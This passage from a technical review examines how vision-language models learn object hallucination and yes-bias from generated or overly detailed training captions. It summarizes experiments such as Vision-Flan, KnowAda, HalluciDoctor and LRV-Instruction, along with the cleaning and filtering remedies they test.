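A model can also hallucinate by agreeing that an absent object is present. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied in *Vision-Flan* how this tendency changes with the amount of generated instruction data. They first assembled 187 human-labelled tasks from academic datasets, such as reading text in photographs and identifying bird species. Seven graduate students prepared the data and wrote the instructions, and the collection has 1.66 million examples.

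Xu and colleagues took a LLaVA-type model that had only been pre-trained on captions and tuned it on these tasks. They then trained it further on between 100 and 158,000 of the records that GPT-4 had written for LLaVA. With more of these records, the model answered yes more often on POPE, even about objects that were not in the images.

The loss argument allows two explanations. The records contain false statements about objects, as the *HalluciDoctor* audit found, and the student may have learned to make similar ones. Or the student may have learned to answer yes by default. GPT-4 worked from captions and boxes that name what is present, so it probably wrote few questions about absent objects. If nearly every yes-or-no question in the training text has the answer yes, a student lowers its loss by answering yes when it can't tell from the picture, even if all the answers in the training text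 are true. Xu and colleagues varied the number of records but not their accuracy, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Retraining on a cleaned version of the LLaVA data, described later, tests the effect of the false statements more directly.

A small amount of generated data did not noticeably increase object hallucination. The *Vision-Flan* model scored 85.9 on POPE after training on the human-labelled tasks and 86.1 after further training on 1,000 GPT-4 records. LLaVA-1.5, whose training data included the LLaVA records and eight academic datasets, scored 83.6. The comparison with LLaVA-1.5 slightly favours *Vision-Flan*, because one of its tasks closely resembles POPE, with questions such as "Are there any animals in the photo?"

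The 1,000 records had a much larger effect on LLaVA-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades open-ended answers. They raised the score from 38.5 to 78.3, but adding more records lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the generated data mostly taught the model to answer in a format people prefer. The model had previously learned to give very short answers from the human-labelled tasks.

Another of their experiments suggests that LLaVA-Bench is a poor measure of how well a model uses the picture. In the version trained only on human-labelled tasks, they replaced the language model with LLaMA 2 Chat, a text model that had not been tuned to interpret the image features. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 38.5 to 69.9, while the score on MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning, fell from 1,538 to 853.

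Training order also mattered. When Xu and colleagues mixed the 1,000 generated records into the human-labelled data instead of training on them afterwards, the LLaVA-Bench score was only 52.7. The text used last in training may therefore influence a model's style more than its quantity would suggest. All of these results involve a text-only teacher, so they do not show how much bias or hallucination an image-reading teacher would pass on.

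### Captions from image-reading teachers

In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent (2025) pretrained LLaVA-type models on 20 million captions from each of several sources. One source was Recap-DataComp-1B, an earlier dataset of web images recaptioned by a vision-language model. Another was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The third was their own dataset, Hunyuan-Recap100M, captioned by a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that they had trained to hallucinate less.

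GPT-4o measured hallucination by splitting each caption into visual details and judging whether each was true. The table gives the share of captions with no false details and each trained model's average score on 14 other benchmarks.

| Source of training captions | Training captions with no false detail | Trained model's captions with no false detail | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
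| Recap-DataComp-1B | 29.7% | 33.8% | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.3% | 65.1% | 57.8 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 77.9% | 73.9% | 58.3 |

The students again rank in the same order as their training data. The first two columns do not show whether students improve on their teachers, because the test images differ. The 48.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, comes from a separate collection of Chinese web images.

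Length is less likely to explain the difference here than in the BLIP experiment. The Hunyuan captions are about twice as long as those in Recap-DataComp-1B (103 against 49) and contain more details, yet the model trained on them hallucinated less. But the two datasets also cover different images, which could explain some of the difference. GPT-4o judged the captions and had also written the first drafts of the examples used to train the Hunyuan captioner, so it may favour captions in a similar style.

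The Qwen and Hunyuan captions allow a closer comparison, since one captioner is a retrained version of the other. The students differed by 8.7 points in the share of captions without a false detail, but by only 0.5 points on average across the other benchmarks, which mostly test skills such as reading documents and answering science questions. A developer who looked only at that average could miss most of the difference in hallucination. After both students had the same light fine-tuning, the gap in hallucination-free captions was still 5.7 points.

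### Systematic and scattered errors

False training text can also damage a capable recent model. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) tried to correct Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's mistakes by training it on questions it had failed. They generated pairs of yes-or-no questions from human annotations and kept the pairs on which the model disagreed with the stored answers. One author then checked 100 of these apparent failures. The model was clearly wrong in 45 cases, the stored answer was wrong in 37, and the rest were ambiguous. Selecting failures had concentrated the wrong stored answers, because a correct response looks like a failure when the stored answer is wrong.

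Qi and Wang trained the model on unfiltered pairs and, separately, on pairs that three AI judges had verified. They tested the original and resulting models on 747 new pairs that a person had labelled without seeing the stored answers. Accuracy was 87.4% for the original model, 80.8% after training on the unfiltered pairs, and 92.4% after training on the verified ones.

The harm was concentrated in negated questions about absent objects, such as "Is there no toaster in the image?" for a picture without a toaster. Accuracy on these fell from 88.0% to 4.0% after the unfiltered training, so the model had learned to give the wrong answer. False labels were not the only cause, since accuracy also fell to 65.9% after the verified training because such questions were rare in the training data. None of the benchmarks Qi and Wang used during development revealed the unfiltered model's problem, although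 one was a version of POPE with corrected labels.

The false answers in this experiment came from annotations and templates, not from a teacher model, but the loss is computed the same way for both. The effect may be stronger here than for a false word in a caption, because each training answer was a single sentence of about 11 tokens, and Qi and Wang gave the opening "yes" or "no" double weight in the loss.

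Wrong answers did much less harm in an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen3-VL model on geometry solutions written by a larger one. Of the teacher's 1,645 solutions that reached an answer, 482 (29%) were wrong. With a training set based on 900 problems, the student scored 47.3% when trained on all the finished solutions and 48.1% when trained only on the correct ones. The uncertainty range for this difference includes zero, but also a loss of about three points. The unfiltered set had more examples, which may have offset some of the harm.

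The kitchen example suggests why the two results differ. A teacher's mistakes in geometry probably vary from problem to problem, so the student has no consistent error to learn. The wrong labels for negated questions followed a pattern that the model could pick up from the wording. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the overall error rate is not enough to predict the damage. A 5% error rate could be almost harmless if the errors are scattered, but serious if they all involve the same kind of scene, such as clocks above stoves.

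### Faults other than hallucination

A student model can pick up faults unrelated to false statements about the image. The teacher model that Yang and colleagues used ran out of tokens before reaching an answer on 22% of the geometry problems. Students trained on all of its solutions finished 69% of the test problems, compared with 74% for students trained only on the finished solutions.

Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution and then adjusts its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. These students finished 63% of the problems. Another group finished 76% after learning from correct solutions, but dropped to 62% after on-policy distillation.

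The teacher's feedback helped little because it depended on what the student had already written. In solutions that ran too long, the teacher always put the probability of stopping below 0.1%. Yang and colleagues cite a related finding from Qiu and colleagues (2026) on hallucination, that when the text so far contains an error, the teacher's predictions also move towards that error. For example, if a student has written "The clock on the wall shows" about an image with no clock, even an accurate teacher is likely to predict a time.

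Repetitive phrasing is another common fault. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an image and video encoder at Meta on generated video captions. Using these instead of users' captions made the encoder better at matching videos with text but worse at classifying videos. The team found repetition in about 3% of the generated captions and suspected that it had caused the drop in classification performance. They then used a small language model to rewrite the captions without the repetition, but this does not establish that repetition was the cause.

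Training text can also teach a model to describe some people's surroundings more fully than others'. Hirota and colleagues measured how often captions mention each type of object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. The average gap was 24.9 points in the ShareGPT4V captions and 30.5 points in captions written by the model trained on them. The gap grew from 9.9 to 16.3 points for FuseCap, but only from 7.0 to 7.8 for COCO's human-written captions. The evidence that training amplifies this gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it amplifies false objects.

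Training on a narrow set of examples can weaken skills the examples do not cover. To preserve their model's general abilities, Qi and Wang mixed in 12,000 ordinary examples. The model itself had written the answers to about two thirds of them. Training on the 12,000 examples alone reduced the model's accuracy on a two-image comparison task from 74.3% to 48.4%. Adding examples with several images partly reversed the loss, which suggests that the lack of variety was a larger problem than any false statements in the answers.

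### Repeated training on generated text

Generated text often passes through more than one model, as most of ShareGPT4V's captions did.

Copying alone does not make errors accumulate. If every student in a chain reproduced the frequencies in its training text exactly, 12.5% of the captions of clockless kitchens would mention a clock in every round. The rate rises if the students also make new mistakes. If each student added a clock to 2% of these captions that did not yet mention one, the rate after ten rounds would be 1 − 0.875 × 0.98¹⁰, or 28.5%.

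In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) trained the captioning model BLIP-2 on its own captions for ten rounds. In each round, the model captioned the same 1,000 COCO images, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the new captions. For comparison, they trained one copy on COCO's human captions and another repeatedly on the captions from before the first round.

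The captions became less fluent and less grammatical, but their vocabulary grew, whereas earlier studies found that the vocabulary of text-only language models shrank when they trained repeatedly on their own output. CLIP's rating of how well the captions matched the images rose until the third round and then fell. After ten rounds the model scored 0.017 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, compared with 0.039 for the copy that kept training on the first captions.

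Adding a model that stayed fixed slowed the decline. When Hu and colleagues added captions from a second vision-language model without retraining it, the BLEU-4 score after ten rounds was 0.071. They also tested an image generator that made new pictures for the captions. The score was 0.032 when the generator stayed fixed and 0.009 when it too was retrained every round.

None of these measures counts hallucinations. BLEU-4 penalises a true caption that is worded differently from the human ones, and CLIP can still give a high score to a caption with one invented object. The experiment therefore shows that repeated training can damage a model's writing, but not whether it makes false statements more common. Its conditions, ten rounds on 1,000 images, were also much harsher than those of the ShareGPT4V pipeline, which used one intermediate model and 1.2 million images.

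## How accurate text can also teach a model to guess

A student model can learn to hallucinate even when every statement in its training text is true, because accurate captions can describe details that the student cannot detect in the images. It can then lower its loss on those details only by mentioning them about as often as the captions do, whether or not a given picture contains them.

### Kitchen clocks with accurate captions

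Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 kitchen photographs show a clock. This time the captions mention a clock for exactly those 200, so no caption is false. But the student cannot detect clocks, perhaps because its image encoder works at a low resolution, and it cannot infer from anything else in the pictures which kitchens have one.

The student has to treat all 1,000 kitchens alike, so by the loss argument in the previous section, its loss is lowest if it mentions a clock with 20% probability.

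If the student samples its captions for 1,000 new kitchens of the same kind, it will mention a clock in about 200 of them. Because it mentions clocks at random and only one kitchen in five has one, about 40 of the mentions will be true and 160 will be false.

More generally, suppose a detail is present in a share p of the pictures that the student cannot tell apart. The student will mention it in about a share p of new pictures of this kind, whether or not it is there, so a share 1 − p of those mentions will be false. The false share is highest for rare details, which are common in dense captions. With 100 different details, each present in 1% of kitchens and none visible to the student, a caption would mention one of them on average, and 99% of these mentions would be false.

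A student that always picks the most probable word would never mention a clock here. But as in the earlier kitchen example, it would still mention nonexistent clocks wherever a visible feature made a clock likely.

### Guessing in language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for text-only models. When a model cannot work out the answers to some of its training questions, it can still reduce its loss on them by learning which answers such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call answering this way a "blind guess" and predict that the model will do it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

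They tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

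A second test used trivia questions. One model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, and it gave this answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on random questions, and its use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity. A model's response to questions it can't answer therefore depends on the training answers to questions of that kind, as assumed in the clock example.

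### Removing details the student cannot make out

If the captions in the clock example left out the clocks, the student would stop inventing them. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) tried this with real captions. Their method, KnowAda, edits the captions to suit a particular student before fine-tuning.

First, Google's Gemini model reads a caption and writes questions that the caption answers, typically about 13. The student then looks at the image and answers each question ten times, with some randomness. Gemini marks each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the caption, which gives every question a difficulty score:

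difficulty = wrong answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

A question counts as unknown to the student if its difficulty is above a chosen threshold. Finally, Gemini removes the parts of the caption that answer unknown questions or makes those parts less specific, and it leaves the rest unchanged.

One caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked under the track. Suppose the student gets the type of vehicle on the track wrong in four of ten answers and the number of limousines wrong in six, so the difficulties are 40% and 60%. A threshold of 50% makes only the number of limousines unknown, while the 20% threshold that Yanuka and colleagues used in their main tests makes both details unknown. In their example of a rewritten caption, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles" and the Sahara hotel becomes "a hotel".

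The study fine-tuned three student models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on photographs from DOCCI, a collection with long human-written captions. Each model was trained once with the human captions, which average 122 words, and once with captions Gemini wrote for the same photographs, which average 92. Human judges then checked the statements in the students' captions against the pictures. The table gives the results before and after adapting the training captions. Coverage is the number of correct statements divided by the number of statements in a reference caption.

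| Student | Training captions | Contradicted statements | Coverage | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Human | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| LLaVA-7B | Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |
| PaliGemma | Human | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
| PaliGemma | Gemini | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% | 72 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA | Human | 51.8% → 34.5% | 31.4% → 22.5% | 100 → 53 |
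| TinyLLaVA | Gemini | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% | 71 → 51 |

LLaVA-7B made many more contradicted statements when trained on the human captions than on the Gemini captions, but adapting both sets reduced the gap from 14.1 points to 1.3. This fits the idea that the human captions did harm because they were too detailed for the model. By Yanuka and colleagues' count, the average human caption answers 6.3 questions that LLaVA-7B can't answer, compared with 5.2 for the average Gemini caption.

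The gap is not a general result, however. It is only 1.4 points for PaliGemma, and for TinyLLaVA it is 0.3 points in the other direction. (The paper gives 51.8% as both the contradicted and the correct share for TinyLLaVA after human captions. The two should add up to 100%, so one is a misprint and the contradicted share may be 48.2%.)

The judging also covered only 20 images and an average of about 175 statements per model. If the statements were independent, the 14.1-point gap for LLaVA-7B would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Statements about the same image are not independent, so the true margin is wider.

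Yanuka and colleagues also had Gemini score captions for 4,000 images by comparing each statement with a reference caption. On this measure, all three students did worse when trained on human captions, by 8.1 points for LLaVA-7B, 2.7 for PaliGemma and 14.9 for TinyLLaVA. But the automatic check doesn't use the picture, and its results differ a good deal from the human judgements. For the PaliGemma model trained on Gemini captions, Gemini rated 38.9% of the statements as contradicted, while the human judges rated 19.0% that way.

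### Unknown details or simply too many details?

The adapted captions are shorter as well as easier. The human captions shrank from 122 words to about 81 for LLaVA-7B, and the student's own captions became half as long. Since errors were more common towards the end of the captions, a shorter caption could have fewer errors regardless of which details it left out.

To separate the two effects, Yanuka and colleagues repeated the procedure for LLaVA-7B but removed random details instead of unknown ones. On the automatic measure, contradicted statements fell from 47.2% to 34.7% with random removal and to 33.7% with KnowAda. Random removal produced more than nine tenths of KnowAda's improvement. Coverage was slightly better with KnowAda (25.8%) than with random removal (23.9%).

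Yanuka and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that unknown details are harmful. The result better supports the weaker claim that reducing detail helps this student model, and that choosing the details carefully helps a little more. The comparison is also imperfect because about half of the questions were unknown to LLaVA-7B, so random removal would also have removed many unknown details.

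KnowAda's choice of details depends on the student. Only about half of the unknown questions were common to all three models, so a caption too hard for one student may suit another. A developer using the method has to question each new student and rewrite the captions for it.

### Later tests with newer students

In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic comparison with two newer student models, InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They fine-tuned both on 9,647 human captions from DOCCI and tested them on a different set of images. They measured factuality, the share of a caption's statements that are true, and coverage, the share of questions about the image that another model can answer from the caption alone.

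| Student | Training captions | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None (original model) | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Human | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Generated | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None (original model) | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generated | 69.9% | 63.5% |

The human captions made both students less accurate and barely increased their coverage. The generated captions, for the same DOCCI photographs, improved both measures. Min and colleagues produced them with their own method, which lists a model's typical mistakes and omissions on about 30 images and adds the list to the prompt as advice. In their other experiments, each model writes its own captions this way. If the students did so here too, the captions would mostly mention things they can make out, which could explain why the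 captions did no harm.

Min and colleagues also found the effect without training. When they put three human-written captions into the prompt as examples, factuality fell from 64.1% to 49.4% for InternVL3.5-4B and from 68.3% to 49.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It fell less for stronger models, from 79.2% to 73.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 83.6% to 81.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Min and colleagues attribute the drop in factuality to models imitating the examples' level of detail and describing more than they can perceive. Another possible cause is that weak models copied objects from the examples into their own captions. Either way, the pattern suggests that detailed human captions are riskier for small students than for strong ones.

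### Learning when to stop

Detailed captions can also affect when a student model stops writing. At each step, a language model divides probability between ordinary words and a special end marker, and the text ends when it produces the marker. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) studied what leads LLaVA-1.5 to produce this marker in *Less is More*.

Researchers measured the model's probability of producing the end marker after each sentence of a description, then altered the input. The model was more likely to stop when they added noise to the image, which left less to describe. It was less likely to stop when they placed an unrelated picture beside the original or hid the first 30 tokens of the description. The model's tendency to stop therefore depends on how much of the visible content the text has already covered.

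Training on very detailed text can weaken this tendency. Suppose a student has described everything it can make out and gives the end marker a probability of 40%, but the training caption continues with "A small clock". Training then raises the probability of "A" and lowers that of the end marker, because the probabilities must add up to one. After many such captions, the student keeps writing when it has nothing reliable to add.

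Yue and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which changes the loss. Wherever the training text continues, they leave the end marker out of the calculation, so training no longer lowers the marker's probability. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with this loss for one more pass over the LLaVA instruction data. Its average caption length fell from 100.6 to 76.2, its CHAIR per caption from 50.0% to 36.8%, and its CHAIR per object from 15.4% to 11.3%. The share of real objects it mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. Further training with the ordinary loss left hallucination at about its original level.

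The other remedy is a data filter. An existing model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, reads each training record and supplies the probability e of the end marker at every position. The record's score is

score = −Σ log(1 − e), over positions where the text continues, + log(e), at the position where it ends.

A high score means that the text often continues where the model would have stopped, while its actual ending teaches the model little about stopping. For example, if we count only the positions at the ends of sentences, a three-sentence caption where e is 5% and 40% after the first two sentences and 70% at the end scores 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20. A second three-sentence caption, with values of 5%, 10% and 20%, scores 0.16 − 1.61 = −1.45. The filter would remove the first caption sooner.

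Yue and colleagues trained LLaVA 7B with the ordinary loss on several versions of the LLaVA data.

| Records removed | Length of training text | Length of model's captions | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | Share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| 10% with the highest scores | 171.7 | 63.7 | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| 20% with the highest scores | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
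| 30% with the highest scores | 166.7 | 49.2 | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% |
| 20% at random | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| 20% with the lowest scores | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Removing the lowest-scoring records hardly changed the average length of the training text, yet the model's captions became much longer and less accurate. This is good evidence that the filter works through the end marker and not simply through the length of the training text. How much the filter helps is less certain, because each result comes from a single training run. Random removal lowered CHAIR per object by two points, and the best filter lowered it by only 1.2 points more.

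Ending descriptions earlier also removes some true statements. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained with the altered loss on the full instruction data, 72% of the objects it no longer mentioned were hallucinations and 28% were in the picture. Neither remedy improved scores on POPE, as expected, since answering its yes-or-no questions does not involve deciding when to end a description.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of accurate detail. They used the generated LLaVA data as training text, and the *HalluciDoctor* audit found many false statements in that data. Yue and colleagues did not check whether the removed records were accurate, so the filter may have helped partly by removing false text. A model that has finished describing a picture would tend to predict an ending whether the next sentence was too detailed or invented.

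### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Yanuka and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on research into language models that learn new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each of thousands of questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", many times. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of true facts, with a different share of unknown facts in each, and tested it on other questions.

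The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, but they did a great deal after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

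As in the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, training the model to answer "I don't know" helped. When half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes. When the unknown answers were replaced with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after 50 passes, and 61.8% of its answers were right at both points.

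Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in a later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models and then trained a model on invented facts about invented places. The model began to make mistakes about real places when the invented ones had realistic names, but it forgot almost nothing when they had random codes for names, even after a million new facts. If the damage came from learning to guess, the form of the names should not matter. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

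This weakens the analogy with captions. Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues measured how a model loses facts it once had, whereas a student that invents a clock may never have been able to see one. The harm from captions also appeared sooner. LLaVA-7B was already much less accurate after three passes over the human DOCCI captions, while the unknown facts did almost no harm after five to ten. A student can learn how often captions mention clocks without memorising any single caption. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are the closer parallel, because they measured how a model responds to questions it cannot answer.

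In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) describe the closest method to a text-only version of KnowAda. They split the answers in an instruction dataset into separate claims, questioned Qwen3-4B repeatedly to find which claims it could recall, and rewrote the answers without the claims it could not. They also made three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of answers, in which 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims were known to the model. When models trained on these sets wrote short biographies, evidence supported 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims, respectively.

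Shorter training answers cannot explain this result, because the answers with only known claims were the longest, at 16.5 claims on average against 13.8 and 12.6. The result is therefore better evidence that the choice of content matters than KnowAda's comparison with random removal. But the model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two, so part of its advantage comes from avoiding the hardest subjects. In Becker and colleagues' main experiment, training on the rewritten answers reduced the number of supported claims in the biographies from 5,061 to 2,561.

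## Finding and removing false statements in generated data

The LLaVA data alone has 158,000 records, far too many for a small research team to check by hand. Developers have therefore used other models to find the false statements, or changed how the teacher model writes so that it makes fewer. Student models trained on the repaired data hallucinate less, but the checking models also make mistakes, including some of the same ones as the teacher.

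### How HalluciDoctor checks a caption

*HalluciDoctor*, whose audit of the LLaVA data appeared earlier, is mainly a cleaning method. Yu and colleagues reasoned that if several models answer a question about something that is not in the picture, their answers will tend to differ. The method has five steps:

1. A parser splits the text into short claims about objects, attributes and relations, such as "man next to river".
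2. ChatGPT writes a question that each claim would answer.
3. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) look at the image and answer the question.
4. A small language model scores how well each answer matches the claim, from 0 to 1, and the method averages the three scores.
5. If the average is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim and repairs the sentence around it, without adding anything in its place.

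The question for the backpack that GPT-4 placed near the left rear wheel of the SUV could be "What is near the left rear wheel?" If the three models answer "a suitcase", "a backpack" and "a man", with match scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and ChatGPT deletes the backpack. If the scores for the claim that the SUV is black are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the average is 0.8 and the claim stays.

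This method can't directly check counts, such as whether there are really two backpacks, because ChatGPT is prompted not to write "How many" questions.

The threshold of 0.5 is a compromise. Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on data cleaned at several thresholds and averaged six measures of hallucination. The average fell from 21.7% without cleaning to 13.8% at a threshold of 0.5, while the score on the MME benchmark rose from 1,149 to 1,207. At 0.9, hallucination was about the same (13.6%), but the MME score dropped to 739, probably because the method had deleted most of the true claims too. They chose the threshold using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the final figures may be slightly too favorable.

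### Retraining on the cleaned data

Cleaning reduced the share of LLaVA sentences with a false object from 28.1% to 8.3%, as measured in the audit. False relations fell from 36.0% to 20.7% and false attributes from 33.7% to 17.1%, which still left many errors.

Yu and colleagues also made a version with added counterexamples, to weaken the link between objects that often occur together. They pasted a frequently hallucinated object into photographs where it would be unusual and added a sentence such as "There is also a car in the image." To find suitable photographs, they looked for objects that often appear with the hallucinated object's usual companion but rarely with the hallucinated object. Within certain limits, an object's score is the number of images it shares with the companion divided by the number it shares with the hallucinated object. For a car, whose usual companion is a road,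 horses would score 40 ÷ 5 = 8 if they appeared with roads in 40 images and with cars in 5. A photograph of horses would therefore be a good place to add a car.

They then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, another open model from 2023, on each version of the data. The table gives the share of sentences with errors in the models' descriptions of 500 other images.

| Student | Training data | False object | False relation | False attribute |
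|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original LLaVA | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned, with counterexamples | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Original LLaVA | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned, with counterexamples | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% |

The *Vision-Flan* experiments left open whether the LLaVA records make models answer yes too often because they contain false statements or because they contain few questions about absent objects. The cleaning results suggest that false statements cause a good part of the bias. Cleaning mainly changes those statements, and it raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy in POPE's popular setting from 65.6% to 74.0%. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the model answered yes to about 72% of the questions before cleaning and 55% afterward.

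Cleaning also shortened the average record from 96.1 to 87.8 words, and less detailed training text can reduce hallucination by itself. Length is probably not the main explanation, because the researchers compared descriptions of similar length and the error rate per object also fell, from 12.0% to 5.9% for MiniGPT-4. But they did not test deleting the same amount of text at random. In the KnowAda study, random deletion produced over 90% of the improvement, although it removed a larger share of the text.

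The checkers also hallucinate. If two of them fail to detect a small object, the method may delete a true statement about it. MiniGPT-4 was both a checker and a model trained on the cleaned data, so cleaning may have helped it partly by removing details it could not detect. This would fit the smaller drop in false objects for mPLUG-Owl, which was not a checker, but the two models also differ in other ways.

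### Restricting and rewriting the text

Another approach is to prevent the teacher model from adding details. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) presents CAP2QA, a method that prompts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write question-answer pairs using only the human-written COCO captions. The prompt forbids questions that can't be answered from the caption. A filter then removes pairs with phrases such as "according to the caption". The final dataset has about 874,000 pairs.

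The researchers fine-tuned one copy of InstructBLIP on these pairs and another on the LLaVA data, then asked both which objects were in COCO images. The copy trained on LLaVA data named a false object in 76% of its answers, compared with 9% for the copy trained on CAP2QA data. The CAP2QA copy also named a larger share of the real objects, 32% compared with 21%.

The training answers average 5.4 words for CAP2QA and 60.7 for LLaVA, so the gap between 76% and 9% overstates the difference in accuracy. Shorter answers do not explain why the CAP2QA model named more real objects, but the LLaVA data may have been too difficult for the small 1.3-billion-parameter language model in this test. Restricting the teacher to a short caption also limits what the student can learn, because the caption leaves out most of the picture.

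ReCaption, introduced in *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), rewrites existing captions instead. The researchers started with 500 of the descriptions used to train MiniGPT-4. ChatGPT extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives from each description and wrote five new captions containing them. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on these captions.

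All four models gained accuracy on POPE's popular setting, by 2.4 to 12.4 points. But the largest gains were for LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT, which had answered yes to every question. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 61.9%, and its scores imply it still answered yes for about 69% of absent objects.

ReCaption does not check anything against the image, so it cannot identify a false noun in the original description. It can also introduce errors, as when "two ducks" becomes "a flock of ducks" in an example from Wang, He and colleagues. They attribute the improvement to several captions sharing the same key words, which they believe helps the model connect those words with the image. This is plausible, since the wording ChatGPT adds varies between versions while the key words stay the same. A plain request to rewrite the description helped less.

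### Adding questions with the answer no

Other developers have tried to counter the bias towards answering yes by changing the training data. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces LRV-Instruction, a dataset that includes questions and instructions with false premises. GPT-4 wrote the dataset's 400,000 records from Visual Genome's region descriptions and bounding boxes, and from captions of charts and news photographs. Some records ask about an object that isn't in the image, some give a real object the wrong attribute, and others change a fact such as a name or date.

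The researchers fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on this dataset. On MME questions whose correct answer is no, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 54% to 68% and mPLUG-Owl's from 55% to 78%. Their accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes also rose, by 5 and 7 points respectively.

The balance between true and false premises in the training data affects accuracy. In a separate test, a model trained only on records with false premises correctly answered 10% of the questions with true premises. When trained on equal numbers of both kinds, it correctly answered 92% of the questions with true premises and more than 80% of those with false ones.

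The added records also contain errors. Ten experts reviewed a sample of 500 and found 15% of the answers unacceptable.

Learning to answer no does not always make a model's descriptions more accurate. Yu and colleagues trained the same two models once on LRV-Instruction and once on the original LLaVA data. With LRV-Instruction, 24.9% of MiniGPT-4's sentences contained a false object, compared with 35.0% with the LLaVA data. For mPLUG-Owl, the difference was small (30.8% compared with 32.6%), and the model made more attribute errors with LRV-Instruction.

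Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, argue that the false premises GPT-4 writes are often too easy, such as a giraffe in an indoor scene. They also found that different models hallucinate different objects. In descriptions of 2,000 COCO images, MiniGPT-4 most often invented clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often invented people and cars. The two models' lists of ten most common hallucinations shared only one object.

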